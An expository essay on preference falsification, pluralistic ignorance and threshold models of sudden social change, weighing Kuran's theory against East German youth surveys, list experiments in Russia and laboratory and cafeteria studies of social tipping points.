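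People can underestimate support for a view even when nobody is hiding their opinion. Someone with little idea of the true figure will tend to guess near the middle, which is too low if the figure is 87%. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, cite international research on affirmative action that fits this simpler explanation. People underestimated support in countries where a majority approved and overestimated it where only a minority did.

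Men in Saudi Arabia seem to have underestimated support for women working outside the home partly because they rarely discussed it. In a further survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, the average underestimate was about 4 percentage points among men who said their friends and relatives discussed the subject very often, and about 40 points among those who said it came up very rarely. Lack of conversation may have caused the errors, or men may have avoided the subject because they expected disapproval.

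A correction can also change beliefs without changing behaviour. Gavrilets and colleagues' model shows how. In it, a person speaks up for a new norm instead of staying silent if

b + k₁y + k₂w > c

Here b is the practical benefit of supporting the norm, and c is the cost of speaking. The person's own attitude is y and their belief about the average attitude is w, both on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The weights k₁ and k₂ set how much each matters.

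Suppose there is no practical benefit, both weights are 1, and a woman's own attitude is 0.4. If she believes the average is −0.4, the left side is zero and she says nothing. If she then learns from a poll that the average is really 0.4, the left side rises to 0.8. She will now speak if the cost is 0.5 but stay silent if it is 1, even though she knows the true average.

Gavrilets and colleagues conclude that accurate information works best in "loose" cultures, which tolerate unusual behaviour. In "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, they recommend making it safer to speak, for example through anonymity or legal protection. The Saudi results suggest that information can work even where norms seem strict, at least when the first step only means giving up a $5 gift card. Signing up for a job service is also much less visible than taking a job, and the study found clear effects on job searches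 but not on employment.

For protests, an accurate correction may even backfire, as it seems to have done among the Hong Kong students who had guessed too low.

### What the news and online counters show

News reports and online counters can restore part of the full view that the simplest model assumes. A petition page, for example, shows every visitor the same running total of signatures. If the signatures are genuine, visitors can use the total to judge whether enough people have signed to meet their own threshold, but it doesn't show what people who haven't signed think.

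Counting posts for and against something can mislead. Suppose 60 people out of 100 favour a new rule and 40 oppose it, but only 10 supporters and 30 opponents post about it. An accurate count of posters would show 75% opposition. If supporters then become more nervous and five of the ten who post stop, apparent opposition rises to 86%. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a real case among US Republicans. Most support childhood vaccines, but supporters take less part in online discussions where the antivaccine minority dominates.

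Editors and recommendation algorithms add a further bias by choosing what to show. Gavrilets and colleagues give the example of heavy news coverage of antivaccine protests that attract few people. They leave such distortions out of their model. It assumes that people correctly observe the average of what others express, so it can't show how large the effect is.

In a threshold model, people respond to the participation they perceive. If m(r) is the share that appears to be acting when the true share is r, the rule becomes

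r(t + 1) = F(m(r(t)))

A false report can then become true. In Granovetter's second crowd, a rumour that two people are rioting would bring in both people with threshold 2, raising the true total to three, which is enough to bring in everyone else. In his other crowd, a riot that would have included everyone might never start if reporters ignored the first few rioters. A forecaster would need to know m as well as F, and m may differ between people who follow different news.

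Broadcasts can also create common knowledge, because people who watch a popular programme know that millions of others are watching. Chwe looked for signs of this in the prices of US television advertising for 119 brands. He reasoned that common knowledge should be worth most to sellers of products that people prefer when others use them too. Those sellers paid about $1.17 (roughly 20%) more per thousand households than other advertisers, after he accounted for the age, sex, income and other characteristics of the audience. But beer and other products aimed at men dominated this group, so the premium may have more to do with beer drinkers than with common knowledge.

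Someone who sees in a personalized feed that two million people have viewed a post still can't tell whether her colleagues have, which is what she needs to know before objecting to something at work. A well-publicized poll of a random sample includes people who never post or protest, but it can correct a false impression of public opinion only if respondents tell the pollster what they hide from their neighbours.

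## Whether hidden preferences can be shown before the event

People may hide their views from pollsters as well as from their neighbours, so a survey in which everyone praises the government might mean that everyone is content or that everyone is afraid. An analyst can therefore infer hidden discontent almost anywhere, which leaves preference-cascade models open to the objection that no evidence could count against them.

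Suppose a country stays quiet for 20 years and then, within a month, crowds bring down its government. An analyst who explains this by preference falsification might reason as follows:

1. Most people privately opposed the government. Nobody recorded this at the time, so the analyst infers it from the revolt.
2. The 20 quiet years are no objection, because frightened people keep quiet.
3. The revolt confirms the explanation, because people were at last showing what they had wanted all along.
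4. If the revolt had never come, the analyst would have said that people were still afraid.

The argument that hidden opposition explains the revolt is circular, because the revolt is the only evidence for that opposition. Some of its premises are weaker than others, though.

Frightened people keep quiet, so calm is poor evidence that a population is content. But if hidden discontent makes revolt more likely, a long calm is still some evidence against such discontent. Suppose an observer thinks a country is equally likely to be content or full of hidden opponents, and that the chance of a revolt each year is 1% if it is content and 5% if it is full of hidden opponents. After 20 years without a revolt, the observer should lower the probability of widespread hidden opposition from 50% to about 30%.

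The crowd is weaker evidence of what people wanted beforehand because, on Kuran's own theory, joining the opposition becomes the safe choice once it seems likely to win. Kuran noted in a 1989 article that many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini's camp as the Shah's defeat came to look probable. A crowd of a million may therefore include many people who preferred the old government and are now hiding that. In the same article, Kuran complained that after a revolution "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can explain it with almost any social theory, a complaint that also applies to writers who use his.

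### One revolution and the theory

Kuran compared his approach to medical research on why people who seem healthy die suddenly of heart attacks. The comparison helps to separate the charge that a particular explanation cannot be proved from the charge that the theory cannot be tested. If a family cremates a body before anyone examines it, a doctor who blames a heart attack may never be able to prove it. The theory of heart disease is still testable, because doctors can examine other patients.

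Nobody can now survey Iranians as they were in 1977, so an explanation of that revolution may remain untestable. Researchers can still test whether people elsewhere hide their views and whether they act differently when they learn that others agree, as in the Saudi experiment. The list experiment in Hong Kong found that students were hiding one sensitive view but not another, so the method does not always find concealment.

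*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer experiments that test whether Kuran's model can explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. The model could fail this test if, for instance, simulated governments fell every few weeks or never fell at all. Passing would show that the model's assumptions can produce the right pattern, but not that they produced any actual revolution.

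### Whether a prediction of surprise can fail

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, returned to his earlier prediction that revolutions would keep surprising people. On this view, the theory predicts that specific forecasts will fail wherever people conceal what they want.

The article appeared in a symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Another contributor, Randall Collins, argued that sociologists can predict such events if they have the right theory and accurate data, and cited his own forecast of the Soviet collapse as proof. Charles Tilly doubted that revolutions are alike enough for one general model to cover them, and wanted sociologists to look for smaller causal mechanisms that combine differently in each case.

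Collins did make his forecast before the Soviet collapse. Sanderson (1995) recalled in *re: collapse*, a message to a sociologists' mailing list, that Collins wrote it around 1980 and published it in a 1986 book. Collins based it on the idea that the Soviet Union had overextended its empire. Sanderson added that Collins may simply have been lucky.

One such success does little to weaken Kuran's claim, which concerns the timing of popular uprisings. If hundreds of scholars publish bold forecasts, a few will come true by chance. A scholar can also forecast that an overstretched empire will break up without saying when, or whether crowds will be involved. Collins could therefore have been right about the empire without being able to predict when people would protest.

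Jack Goldstone argued that experts could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–91. Chazel (2003), in *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions*, summarizes Goldstone's three warning signs: a state that is losing control of its resources and its people's obedience, elites that have turned against the state and one another, and a large part of the population that is ready to protest. Chazel accepts that a country with all three signs is moving towards a revolutionary situation, but thinks it remains too uncertain whether people will mobilize. The third sign also assumes that observers can tell how many people are ready to protest, which is difficult if people hide their discontent.

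The weaker Kuran's prediction is, the harder it is to refute. The prediction that some future revolution will surprise somebody can hardly fail. Kuran returned to the argument after the Arab uprisings of 2011 in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, where he argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from expressing their political preferences. That may well be true, but the absence of an uprising in a dictatorship would not refute it, because the claim is only that one is possible.

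A prediction that nobody will consistently forecast revolts is much riskier. Say there are 100 repressive countries, two of which have a revolt in an average year, and a forecaster names five of the 100 every January for ten years. If the forecaster is guessing, about one of the 50 warnings should come true. If 15 did, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

But continued surprise would support many other theories just as well. Revolts would also surprise people if they depended on accidents, secret decisions by generals or events that changed people's minds in a week. Kuran's explanation would gain support only if forecasts failed more often where people hide their preferences more.

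The political scientist Pepinsky and his co-authors tested a prediction of this kind. They modelled investors who each know their own tolerance for risk but not other people's, and who sell if they expect others to sell. The model implied that the better economic conditions are today, the less anyone can know about the likelihood of a financial crisis later, and a new dataset supported this. Because the prediction specifies when forecasting should be harder, the data could have contradicted it. A similar test of Kuran's theory would measure how much people conceal their preferences in many countries, collect dated forecasts for each country and check whether the forecasts were worst where people concealed most.

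### East Germans before the revolution

East Germany (the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) is the best historical case for testing the charge, because researchers surveyed its citizens before and after the revolution. Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that half a million people joined a revolt in June 1953, which the government put down violently. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig began marching every Monday. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, the Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and the GDR ceased to exist the following October.

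For *Now out of Never*, Kuran had the Allensbach polling institute ask East Germans in February and March 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise. The poll was taken after the event, but hindsight probably lowered that share, since people tend to exaggerate how much they foresaw. The poll supports the claim that the revolution was a surprise, but doesn't show that hidden preferences were the reason.

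*Now out of Never* cites two sources as evidence of what people wanted before the revolution. One is a 1983 article by Henry Hart on how East Europeans would vote if they could, which covers Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria but not East Germany. The other is a set of tables from the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig. The institute's director, Walter Friedrich, distributed the tables at a conference in 1991, but his staff had collected most of the answers before the first march.

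*Mentalitätswandlungen der Jugend in der DDR* (Friedrich 1990), an article on changing attitudes among East German youth, describes how the institute ran its surveys. Groups of apprentices, young workers and students filled in questionnaires together, which made the promise of anonymity believable. The samples weren't representative, mainly for political reasons, but the researchers matched the groups by education, sex and political activity so that they could compare results across years. The authorities kept the results secret until autumn 1989.

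The share of apprentices who agreed without reservation changed as follows:

| Apprentices' answers | Mid-1980s | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly attached to the GDR | 51% (1985) | 18% (October) | no figure |
| Convinced that socialism would prevail worldwide | 50% (1984) | 10% (May) | 3% (October) |
| Identified strongly with the ruling party | 26% (1986) | no figure | 10% (April–May) |
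| Identified strongly with Marxism-Leninism | 14% (1985) | 13% | 9% (May) |
| Described themselves as atheists | 65% (1986) | 64% | 65% |

By October 1989 the marches had already begun, so the last figure on the future of socialism doesn't predate the revolt. The others do.

On their face, these figures suggest that many young people were attached to the GDR in 1985 and had changed their minds by the end of 1988. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that the population had hated its government for decades and was waiting for a chance to show it. Friedrich also reads the figures as a change of mind, and he connects it with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, which the East German leadership refused to copy. At the end of 1988, 83% of the young people surveyed said they liked Gorbachev.

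Two features of the data make it less likely that the young people had always disliked the GDR and only became more honest about it, as a defender of the hidden-preference account could argue. In 1985, 46% of the apprentices surveyed rejected Marxism-Leninism, the state's official doctrine, entirely or almost entirely, while only 6% denied feeling attached to the GDR to the same degree. People too frightened to answer honestly would have had good reason to endorse the doctrine as well. The share of atheists also barely changed, although a general rise in honesty should have lowered it, since cautious citizens of a communist state might also have concealed religious belief.

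Neither point is conclusive. Rejecting an abstract doctrine may have felt safer than disowning one's country, and religion may have become a less sensitive topic earlier. The institute also questioned new groups of young people each time, so its surveys can't show that any individual changed. Friedrich insists that the data are credible, but he ran the institute that produced them.

The same surveys do contain evidence of concealment among members of the ruling party, whose membership was a public preference. In 1986, 81% of the young members surveyed identified strongly with the party, and none said that they hardly did or did not at all. By spring 1989, only 48% identified strongly, 44% had reservations, and 8% identified hardly or not at all. That 8% belonged to a party they rejected on an anonymous form, which is close to the definition of preference falsification. The institute recorded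 this months before the first march. On these figures, concealment grew as people who had once believed in the party lost faith but stayed members.

The authorities also hid public opinion from the public. In a statement of 21 November 1988, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (1988), the institute's director warned that officials were still embellishing reports to their superiors and passing on information selectively. *Now out of Never* quotes a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion that told pollsters not to share it even with friends. An East German could therefore have been mistaken about what others thought even if everyone had been frank with the researchers. Someone who had seen the tables in late 1988 would have known that support was collapsing, but could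 not have learned from them when people would act.

Kuran's theory allows private opposition to grow before a revolution, so the surveys do not refute it. They do count against the claim, often made alongside it, that the revolt reveals a long-held hatred.

### What the marchers said afterwards

For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents and concluded that political rather than economic discontent was a major reason for joining the demonstrations. They also questioned 209 members of opposition groups. According to Lohmann, the interviews for the book took place in November and December 1990, a year after the marches and just after the GDR had ceased to exist. In *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, Opp and Gern (1993) drew on a survey of Leipzig's population from autumn 1990 and also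 singled out political discontent among the incentives they tested.

Many survey respondents said they had believed that their own participation would make a difference. Opp and his co-authors took this as evidence that protesters overestimate their power, and used it to explain why people don't free ride. Lohmann objects mainly to this claim, because everyone knew by the time of the interviews that the marches had succeeded. She doubts that people would have given the same answers if the government had crushed the protests. Opp replied that the surveys are far better evidence of protesters' actual attitudes than Lohmann's formal model, which he criticized for unrealistic assumptions and a lack of data.

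Lohmann's objection is more persuasive on the narrower question of hidden preferences. The pressure to falsify preferences had reversed by late 1990, when few people in Leipzig had anything to gain from admitting that they had been content with the old government and many had a reason to remember themselves as early opponents. An interview from 1990 is fairly good evidence of whether someone marched and with whom, but poor evidence of what that person privately wanted in 1988.

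### Reading thresholds off the marches

The growth of the Monday marches looks like a textbook cascade. *Individual Thresholds and Social Diffusion* (Braun, 1995) showed that simple threshold distributions correspond to well-known hypotheses about how things spread through a population, and illustrated this with turnout in Leipzig.

That correspondence is useful, but it also limits what a good fit can prove. Suppose turnout each week follows the rule

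r(t + 1) = r(t) + r(t) × [1 − r(t)]

Under Granovetter's threshold rule, a protest that starts with 5% of a city can grow to about 10%, 19%, 34%, 56% and 81% over the next five weeks. This happens when the threshold distribution is F(r) = 2r − r², in which low thresholds are more common than high ones. The same formula also describes a city where nobody has a threshold, and each week everyone who hasn't yet marched talks to one randomly chosen resident and joins if that resident has marched. Turnout in the two cities is the same every week, so nobody could tell them apart by analysing the turnout figures.

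Chazel reports that Braun warned, in an earlier article on the Leipzig marches, that a simple threshold model's match with the data does not mean the model is enough to explain the growing turnout. The model also covers only the growth phase, which ended with the march of 6 November. Lohmann puts the size of that march at more than 300,000 and Chazel at nearly 500,000, a gap that would make a large difference to any distribution fitted to it.

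The turnout figures also contain no information about private preferences. Someone who marched on 9 October might have hated the government since 1961, turned against it that summer or come along with a friend. Braun's analysis is therefore evidence about thresholds but not about hidden preferences.

Lohmann's own model shows that a quiet population can revolt suddenly without anyone having hidden what they want. There are N people, and a revolt succeeds if at least K of them take part. Everybody gains equally from success. Each person has a cost of protesting between 0 and 1, drawn at random and known only to that person, and joins if the chance of tipping the outcome is greater than the cost. If everyone with a cost below c joins, then c must satisfy

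C(N − 1, K − 1) × c^(K − 1) × (1 − c)^(N − K) = c

The left side is the chance that exactly K − 1 of the others join, in which case one more person joining makes the revolt succeed. With ten people and three needed, Lohmann finds three solutions, in which each person's chance of joining is 0, about 4% or about 28%. The revolt's chance of success is then 0, about 0.5% or about 57%, respectively.

The people and their preferences are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of one another differ. Everyone in the model wants a new government and knows that everyone else does too. They don't know how hard protesting would be for each of the others, so what is hidden is closer to courage than to opinion. An observer who saw such a population go from complete calm to revolt would be wrong to conclude that people had been concealing their opposition.

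Historians can also point to changes that owe little to concealment. Chazel, discussing Albert Hirschman's work, explains that in 1989 emigration to West Germany went from a private escape to a public event that spurred on those who wanted to stay and change the country. Berliner Zeitung (2025) describes research by Johannes Buggle, Max Deter and Martin Lange on how a comparatively small number of church people gained so much influence on the revolution. Either factor could have operated with or without preference falsification.

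The change in East German protests after the Wall fell could mean either that people's preferences changed or that they revealed ones they had been hiding. In October the marchers chanted "We are the people" and wanted a democratic East Germany. From late November, "We are one people" became more common, and the marches turned towards reunification. Chazel argues that people's real preferences had changed, because the shift began before the make-up of the crowds changed much. He uses this to criticize Kuran for treating private preferences as fixed. Friedrich, however, writes that many East Germans had repressed their German identity and that many had secretly longed for it. If so, the November shift revealed a second hidden preference. Without a measurement of support for reunification from before the Wall fell, neither reading can be ruled out.

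### Studying only the revolts that happened

Kuran's 1989 article covers the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, and he states that he considers only revolutions nobody anticipated. That choice is reasonable for showing that a well-informed government can be taken by surprise, because one clear case is enough. But cases chosen because they were surprising cannot show how often revolutions are surprising.

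Studying only revolutions also gives little evidence about whether hidden discontent leads to revolt. Suppose 50 of 60 dictatorships have widespread hidden discontent, and over ten years five of those 50 have revolutions, as does one of the other ten. The rate of revolution is then 10% with or without widespread hidden discontent. A historian who studied only the six revolutions would find hidden discontent in 83% of them and might take it for an important cause, when it was equally common among all 60 dictatorships.

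Testing whether hidden preferences can be shown before a revolt requires information about countries that stayed quiet and revolts that failed, such as East Germany's 1953 uprising. If that uprising had succeeded, writers would presumably have explained it by the hidden hatreds it exposed, but because it failed, East Germany is usually treated as an example of long obedience until 1989. To return to Kuran's comparison, medical researchers studying heart attacks would record the blood pressure of thousands of living people and wait to see who fell ill, rather than examine only the dead.

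For preference falsification, the equivalent of taking blood pressure is to measure concealment in many countries while they are still calm.

### Measuring a view without asking for it

The list experiment is the most common tool for detecting hidden preferences before the event. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show the control group a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The other group gets the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I want the president to resign".

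If the control group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the other group with 2.6, the sensitive statement must account for the difference:

2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6

In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group sees the same list with one addition, that the president should resign. If that group's average count is 0.6 higher, about 60% of people agree with the added statement. Someone who answers "three" hasn't revealed whether it was one of the three. If only 35% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, the researchers can estimate that about 25% of the population is hiding the view.

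This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If each group has 500 people and answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 points. A gap of 5 points between the list and the direct question could easily be due to chance. The result also applies only to the whole group, so it can't show who is hiding a preference or how many others would have to speak before they did.

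In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues applied the method to support for Vladimir Putin. In surveys in early 2015, respondents said how many of the politicians on a list they supported, and only some of the lists included Putin. Estimates from the lists put his support at about 80% of Russians, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions. The researchers concluded that Putin's approval ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

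Critics who call these models unfalsifiable assume that this kind of evidence cannot exist. If a mass uprising had removed Putin that summer, an analyst who attributed it to years of concealed hatred would have had to explain why four out of five Russians still seemed to support him when nobody could tell how each of them had answered. A sudden change of mind would have been the more plausible explanation.

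List experiments can overestimate or underestimate support. A respondent who supports none of the politicians would have to answer "zero", which reveals that he doesn't support the president. If he says "one" to be safe, the list exaggerates the president's popularity. People may also count less carefully when a list is longer. If they leave out a tenth of an item on average, true support of 80% will look like 70%, and researchers could mistake the missing 10 points for people who claim to support the president out of fear. Researchers can check for this by adding an item that nobody has any reason to lie about and seeing whether the list underestimates that too. Frye and colleagues did so in 2015 and found signs of a small bias of this kind, so real support may have been slightly higher than their estimate.

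When the researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, the lists suggested that Putin was considerably less popular than direct questions implied. But in a 2023 article they warned that undercounting might explain much of the gap, and that list experiments may measure authoritarian leaders' popularity less reliably than their first study had suggested.

Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub did find substantial concealment on a different subject, the war in Ukraine. *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* reports their online survey of Russians in spring 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the war, while the list experiment put support at 53%. If both figures are right, more than a fifth of the people who claimed to support the war did not. Criticizing the war had just become a crime, so one would expect more concealment than in 2015. But the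 undercounting that worried Frye and colleagues could have produced part of the gap, and people who take online surveys may not be typical Russians.

Even by the larger estimate, a slight majority supported the war. No mass revolt followed, and studies of successful revolutions leave out cases like this. Kuran expects many societies with hidden opposition to stay quiet, so one measurement of hidden dissent followed by calm does not refute him. But if a hundred such measurements found revolts no more common where concealment was high than where it was low, that would seriously weaken the case for treating hidden dissent as a warning sign.

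### What would count against the explanation

Someone who attributes a sudden change in public opinion to preference falsification is making claims about the period before it. Several findings would count against the explanation:

- Concealed and open answers gave the same result shortly before the change, in a survey large enough to detect a gap, and checks for miscounting found no problem.
- Repeated anonymous surveys of the same people show that most of those who spoke out had come to their view only in the previous few weeks.
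- The people who spoke out late had held the same view in public all along and were only waiting for a date or a meeting place.
- People already knew how many others agreed with them, and what changed was the punishment for acting.
- When researchers made it safer to speak, or showed people that others agreed, those who had been hiding the view were no more likely to express it.

If people had no hidden preferences, the explanation is wrong. If they changed their minds recently, the explanation might still account for part of the event, as it may have done among young party members in East Germany. If people already knew that others agreed with them, they might still have been falsifying their preferences, but ignorance of one another's views can't be why they waited.

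Critics can always object that respondents were frightened enough to lie even in anonymous surveys. This is sometimes plausible, particularly where respondents suspect the pollster of working for the police. But frightened respondents should also give safe answers to other dangerous questions in the same survey. The East German apprentices who professed attachment to the GDR in 1985 gave an unsafe answer when they disowned Marxism-Leninism.

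## Whether predicted tipping points occur

Threshold models should let someone who knows the thresholds in a group, or the payoffs that produce them, predict whether the group will tip. This is a harder test than explaining a change that has already happened. In VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, three economists argue that historical records clearly document sudden changes but can't show which model would have predicted them. They therefore created small societies in a laboratory, where they could set the payoffs.

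### Societies that outgrow a norm

The working paper *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020; journal article 2021) reports experiments with 1,020 students in San Diego, divided into 54 societies. Most societies had 20 members. In each period a computer paired the members at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it.

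Preferences then drifted towards green. Efferson (2021) explains in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* that anyone who still earned more from blue had a 10% chance in each period of switching to earning more from green. After 14 periods, about three-quarters of a society would, on average, prefer green.

When two people met and chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and whoever had made the rarer choice paid more. The first person to choose green would therefore pay almost the full penalty in nearly every period. Participants knew how quickly preferences were drifting, so they had no reason to go on thinking blue was popular long after it wasn't. The experiment therefore tests thresholds without involving hidden preferences.

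### What the formula means

Let b be the extra amount a person earns from choosing green, p the maximum penalty, and q the share of others choosing green. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share of people choosing the other colour. A person then expects to lose the following amounts to mismatches:

- by choosing green, p(1 − q)², which is the chance of meeting someone who chose blue, 1 − q, multiplied by the penalty, p(1 − q)
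- by choosing blue, pq², for the same reason

The first loss exceeds the second by p(1 − 2q). Green is worth choosing once b is at least as large as that difference, which happens when q reaches 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

This leaves out any hope of influencing others. If a person believes that choosing green now will bring the change forward by g periods, they also count the benefit b for each of those periods. The threshold becomes

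f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + g)b/p

Suppose green pays 14 cents more than blue and the maximum penalty is a dollar. Someone who expects to influence nobody (g = 0) has a threshold of 43%. Someone who expects to hasten the change by two periods has a threshold of 29%. Someone who expects to hasten it by seven periods has a threshold below zero, so that person will switch first.

Andreoni and colleagues define a society's tipping point as the threshold of a person with g = 0, who thinks their own choice makes no difference. Once participation reaches that level, even such people have a reason to switch. In their simulations, societies with a tipping point below 35% almost always abandoned blue, but the chance of change quickly fell to zero as the tipping point rose above 35%.

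The cut-off arises because higher tipping points leave societies with too few instigators. The main simulations assumed that g follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the tipping point is 30%, a person needs a g of at least 1.5 to go first, and about 31% of people meet that threshold. At 35%, about 9% of people would go first, or roughly two in a society of 20. At 40%, only about one person in 740 would, so most societies would have nobody to start the change.

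The 35% figure is the highest tipping point that a society is likely to reach without help, though it is easily misread as the size of the minority needed to change a norm.

### What the societies did

Each of the nine versions of the experiment involved six societies:

| Version | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
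| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early instigators | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model's 96% accuracy covers only the 24 societies in the first four rows, of which it predicted 23 correctly. Half of those societies changed, so predicting the same outcome for all of them would have been right half the time. The result is good evidence that a cut-off exists, but weaker evidence that it is at 35%, because the experimenters tested no fixed tipping point between 30% and 43%.

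In the other 30 societies, the tipping point was 43%, so a forecaster who knew only the payoffs would have predicted no change in any of them, but 16 changed. Andreoni and colleagues explain this as a change in expectations, and estimate that the poll raised the average g by 345% compared with the baseline. But they inferred that increase from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The model fits the result, but nobody could have used it to calculate beforehand how many societies the poll would tip.

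In a poll in period 14, participants stated which colour they preferred, and everyone saw the result. They could already have worked out roughly how many people preferred green, so they probably learned little about the numbers from it. But showing everyone the result at the same moment made it common knowledge and gave them an obvious time to switch.

When participants set the penalty themselves, five of the six societies stayed with blue even after nearly everyone would have been better off with green. According to VoxEU, people who still preferred blue chose high penalties first. Later, people who preferred green did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Participants were especially likely to raise the penalty after a mismatch had cost them money. Early dissent by a few people can therefore lead to a higher penalty for those who dissent later, and a forecaster who treats the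 penalty as fixed would miss this.

The instigators tended to be people who tolerated risk and disliked conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies that eventually changed. Immediate feedback seems to have discouraged them by showing them that nobody was following. Rewarding the earliest instigators produced a group of them in every society, but only half of those societies tipped. The reward did not extend to the slightly more cautious people who had to move next.

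These results show that a threshold model can predict a group's behaviour when the experimenters set the payoffs and tell everyone how preferences are changing. Outside the laboratory, a forecaster would have to estimate b, p and g, and a small error can reverse the forecast. A forecaster who estimates b at 34% of p when it is really 24% will put the tipping point at 33% instead of 38%, and will predict that change is likely when it is unlikely. Few people could estimate the social cost of breaking a real norm precisely enough to avoid such an error.

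### A committed quarter

The best-known estimate of a tipping point is 25%. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, paired players saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name.

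Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and stuck to it. In five groups they made up less than 25% of the members, and all five attempts failed. By the end, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and the new name won a majority every time. In one pair of groups, the group that succeeded had only one more confederate than the group that failed.

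The researchers had predicted this by assuming that people type whichever name they have seen most often in their last 12 or so encounters. If 21% of a group always uses the new name, about one in 200 of the other players will by chance have seen it at least seven times in their last 12 encounters. If the minority is 25%, about one in 70 will have. Those players switch, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. In large simulated groups, the new name spreads to the whole group when the minority is above about 24%, but the switching dies out when it is below that.

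In this model everyone follows the same rule, and people switch at different times only because they meet different partners by chance. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small increase in a minority's size can have a large effect, but not that people have different thresholds. The experiment had only ten groups, and it places the tipping point only somewhere between 21%, the largest minority that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded.

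Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. In *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), their model predicts that a minority of little more than 10% is enough if people remember only their last four encounters, but that 40% is needed if they remember 100. The predicted minority can also be smaller than 10% if people like the new name twice as much as the old one.

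Players also had no reason to care which name won. Efferson compares such conventions with choosing a side of the road. On 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers stopped at 4:50 in the morning, moved from the left to the right, and drove on at 5:00. The change was fast because everyone wanted only to do what other drivers did, whereas people who disagree about abortion or immigration want more than to match their neighbours.

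### Other numbers, and no tipping at all

Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, collected 86 results from 13 papers and found average tipping points of 24% in models and 27% in experiments and observations. They defined the tipping point as the share of adopters when adoption was accelerating fastest, which an analyst can find only afterwards. These averages don't confirm the 25% figure from Centola and colleagues, who measured the size of a minority that never gave in.

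The averages also cover only cases in which the new behaviour won a majority. The review does not independently confirm the two experiments above, because its data include both of them. Tipping was possible at values from 10% to 43%, and some groups never tipped. Only 36% of the real cases that tipped had done so by the time adoption reached 25%, so a campaigner who relied on the average would usually expect success too early.

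Tipping points in environmental norms can be tested outside the laboratory. *Social Tipping Interventions Can Promote the Diffusion or Decay of Sustainable Consumption* (Berger, 2021) studied whether customers at four Swiss university cafeterias chose reusable mugs or paper cups for hot drinks. For eight weeks, signs in three of the cafeterias asked customers to use mugs for the sake of the environment. In two of those, the signs also gave the percentage of drinks sold in mugs the week before. The fourth cafeteria had no signs.

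| Signs in the cafeteria | Mug use before | Last week of signs | Mug use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal and weekly percentage, high mug use at first | 40.9% | 73.6% | 63.8% |
| Appeal and weekly percentage, low mug use at first | 21.3% | 7.3% | fell below 2% |
| Appeal only | 53.5% | 52.2% | 48.9% |

The first two rows match what a threshold model would predict if the tipping point lay somewhere between them. Telling customers that most people use mugs may lead more of them to use one, while telling them that few do may discourage those who already use one. But Berger had not measured anyone's threshold and could only estimate afterwards that the tipping point in the first cafeteria was between 50% and 65%.

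The third row makes that estimate harder to accept as a general rule. Mug use in the appeal-only cafeteria rose to 75.2% in the fourth week of the signs, well above the supposed tipping point, and then fell back to where it had started. Customers there may have had different thresholds, or they may not have noticed how common mugs had become without a weekly figure. The signs may also have attracted attention only for a while. The study covers 162,523 purchases but has only four cases for testing whether groups tip. Mug use in the second cafeteria may also have been falling already before the signs went up.

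*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) uses a threshold model to show how the same campaign could succeed, do little or backfire. The outcome depends on how large a sacrifice the behaviour requires and how willing people are to make it when others do. Turning off the lights in a public bathroom takes almost no effort, so most people's thresholds are probably low. Replacing a two-hour flight with an eight-hour train journey is a much larger sacrifice, so a campaign that persuades a few travellers may not lead anyone else to switch.

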